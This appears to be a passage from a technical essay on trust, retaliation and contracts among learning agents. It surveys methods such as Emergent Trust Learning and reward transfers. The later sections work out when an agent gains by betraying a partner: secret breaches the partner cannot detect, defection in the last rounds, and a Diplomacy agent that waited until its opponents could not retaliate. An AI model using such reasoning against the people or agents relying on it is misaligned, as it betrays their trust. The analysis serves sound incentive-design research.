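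Because the agent measures its partner's gain instead of checking its actions, it doesn't punish a partner that reaches the same result by an unexpected route. Lerer and Peysakhovich found this important in experiments with a grid game and a modified Atari game. But a partner that harms the agent without benefiting adds nothing to its debit, so the agent misses careless breaches like that of the babysitter who paints the nursery. The threshold keeps the agent from overreacting to errors in its own estimates, but it also lets a partner take small gains up to that amount without punishment.

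The method changes the reward by training the cooperative policy on both players' payoffs, but it doesn't subtract reward for breaches. The agent keeps trust because its designers wrote a rule that makes it start by cooperating and return to cooperation, not because it has learned that betrayal leaves it worse off.

### Emergent Trust Learning

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, propose a simpler way to make an agent's conduct depend on its treatment. With Emergent Trust Learning (ETL), an agent learns from its own reward and also keeps a trust value T between −1 and 1. After each step, T changes by

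α × s − β × d + γ × (T̄ − T).

Here s measures how well things went for the agent, d measures harm or unfairness, and T̄ is a smoothed average of past trust. The weights α, β and γ set how strongly trust responds to each. (This γ is not the discount factor.) Suppose α is 0.1, β is 0.3, γ is 0.1, and T and T̄ are both 0.6. A bad outcome with d = 1 and s = 0 lowers trust to 0.3. If T̄ is still about 0.6, a good outcome then raises trust by 0.1, plus about 0.03 because T̄ is higher than T, which brings it to about 0.43.

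T is the agent's trust in others, not their trust in the agent, so ETL doesn't penalize an agent for letting a partner down. It makes an agent cooperate while others seem to treat it well. When T is above 0.5 and conditions are stable, the agent mostly uses the actions it has learned. Otherwise it tries other actions more often, as it also does when its trust has been fluctuating.

ETL needs no messages and no record of which agent did what, so it can be used among strangers. But without that record, an agent that goes hungry because of one greedy neighbour trusts every agent less and may take more from agents that did nothing wrong.

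The hardest of the three tests was a tower with four floors and one agent on each. A platform with four units of food moves down from the top, and each agent may take up to two units. Agents get a reward of 1 per unit eaten and lose 1 if they starve. They change floors at random after every round. Everyone eats if each agent takes one unit. If a single agent instead takes two whenever it can, it averages 1.75 units a round, and the agent at the bottom gets nothing in three rounds out of four.

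ETL agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, whereas two standard learning methods never reached stable cooperation. The ETL agents' success rate was high from the beginning and stayed flat, so their initial settings may have produced much of it. Chen and colleagues found better evidence of learning in a further test, where they forced all the agents to take two units for the first 200 episodes. Success fell almost to zero, but once the agents could choose for themselves, it rose above 90% again after about 3,000 episodes.

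In 30 runs of a grid world with shared resources, ETL agents had fewer conflicts and left more resources at the end than agents that used the same learning method without trust. Chen and colleagues say that individual rewards remained competitive, but their graphs show only conflicts and resources.

The third test was a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each lasting 500 rounds, with a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 5 for exploiting a cooperator. An agent succeeded if it averaged more than 2.5 a round. ETL had the highest success rate against a mixture of strategies that included tit-for-tat, constant defection and two strategies that change their behaviour partway through. An agent can succeed through mutual cooperation or by exploiting a partner that always cooperates, so the success rate doesn't measure trustworthiness. But Chen and colleagues report that, against cooperative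 partners, ETL earned much of its reward from mutual cooperation.

They also report that ETL withdrew cooperation from persistent defectors, but the paper's formula doesn't obviously produce this. If trust settles at a low level, the agent's probability of using its learned action falls towards a small minimum, so it should act almost at random and still cooperate fairly often. The code might handle this case differently.

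### Making promises binding

Agents can agree on a contract before they act, rather than retaliate afterward. Under the contract, anyone who breaks the agreement must compensate the others. Haupt and colleagues have studied learning agents that agree on such transfers of reward.

Suppose that two agents in the prisoner's dilemma agree that a player who defects on a cooperator will pay it 2. The game becomes:

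| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now earns 1 more than defection, whatever the partner does. Any transfer above 1 would make cooperation the better choice. Unlike a designer's penalty of the same size, the transfer also compensates the victim. An agent therefore no longer has to defect to protect itself, and mutual defection stops being an equilibrium.

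Both agents should be willing to sign if they would otherwise defect and earn 1 each. An agent that is already exploiting a trusting partner has no reason to sign, because the contract would reduce its reward from 4 to 3. Voluntary contracts therefore work better for agents that can protect themselves than for people who rely on an agent without realising that they need protection.

The agreement also needs someone to decide whether a player has defected. If the victim can prove only a quarter of breaches, the transfer must exceed 4, everything the defector earned. False alarms do less damage than they do under a penalty, because an honest pair transfer reward to each other and still average 3. But the transfers give each agent a reason to accuse the other falsely.

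### Do real partners impose the cost?

Retaliation and lost trust can replace a penalty only if actual partners respond strongly enough. A June 2026 study of trust between language-model agents measured how much each model checked on its partner. After a previously reliable partner failed twice, checking rose from 2.20 to 2.87 for one model and from 1.33 to 2.51 for another. Some models barely formed trust in the first place.

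These reactions are a weak substitute for the retaliation in the repeated dilemma. Extra checking makes the next breach more likely to be discovered, but it doesn't reduce an agent's reward by itself, so it deters the agent only if the partner also acts on what it finds. A partner that never formed much trust has little to withdraw, so an agent would lose almost nothing by betraying it. The partner's failures in this study also weren't necessarily betrayals. If models respond in the same way to accidents, honest agents will sometimes be distrusted too.

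In Guo and Yang's model of people working with drones, a failure lowers trust less after a long good record, whereas in Coopetition-Gym a full defection always removes 30% of current trust. If real partners are more like the people in that study, an agent could behave well for a long time and then betray its partner without much damage to its reputation.

Pant and Yu offer some evidence that their equations resemble real partnerships. They set the parameters of four environments from the histories of real ventures, and two analysts scored how well the simulated events matched the record. Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make display panels matched on 59 of 60 points, and the alliance between Renault and Nissan on 49 of 60. But the parameters came from the same histories, and Pant and Yu describe the cases as proof that such a fit is possible, not as predictions. The scores also cover whole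 relationships, so they don't show how sharply either company's trust fell after a particular breach.

### Hidden betrayals and last rounds

In TrustDilemma, both agents can see each other's contributions and trust scores, so neither can betray the other in secret. Outside such a simulation, a partner that doesn't notice a breach won't trust the agent any less. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent can't add a move to the debit unless it sees the move and can estimate its value. ETL can respond to a bad outcome without knowing who caused it, but it can't respond to a breach that leaves the outcome looking normal, such as when an agent secretly eats half the food before sending its partner to the rest.

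Retaliation also deters less towards the end of a relationship. Suppose that a partner in the prisoner's dilemma never forgives a defection it notices, notices each one with probability d, and has m rounds left to play after the current one. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 1 by defecting and loses 2dm on average, so it comes out ahead whenever m is less than 1/(2d). If the partner notices every defection, the agent gains only by defecting in the last round. If the partner notices one in ten, the agent gains by defecting in any of the last five rounds, and if it notices one in a hundred, in any of the last 50.

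Gradual loss of trust gives similar results. In the earlier example with the trust multiplier, a defection gained the agent 1.8 in reward and eventually lost it 7.8, but most of that loss came in later steps. With three steps left after the defection, the agent loses at least 2.1, so it should cooperate. With two left, it loses less than the 1.8 it gains, so defecting earns more reward in each of the last three steps. Agents in TrustDilemma can observe the number of the current step, so they can tell when they have reached this point.

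If both players expect defection in the last round whatever happens, neither can punish a defection in the round before it, so defection pays there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Learning agents may not carry it all the way back to the first round, but a designer can avoid the problem by making the end unpredictable. If each round is followed by another with probability γ, then γ acts as a discount factor, and cooperation can last if γ is above 1/3. This doesn't help when a task has an obvious end or when the agent can choose to leave. The tuned deviator in Diplomacy created the equivalent of a last round by waiting to deviate until its opponents were too weak to retaliate.

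Lerer and Peysakhovich's guarantee also fails in the last round, because it requires future cooperation to be worth more to the partner than a breach, and no future cooperation remains. The partner can then betray the agent safely. The agent won't do the same, because its switching rule depends only on what the partner has already done. It would keep cooperating even if no one could notice a breach, but only while it follows this rule. If further training on the game's own payoffs could change the rule, the agent could learn to defect in the last round too.

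A contract can cover the last round if someone enforces it afterwards. An agent that defects in the final round of the example still loses 2, so it gains nothing by waiting until then. But like a penalty, the contract works by taking reward from the agent whenever someone establishes a breach. If the victim never discovers the betrayal, the agent keeps the full 4.
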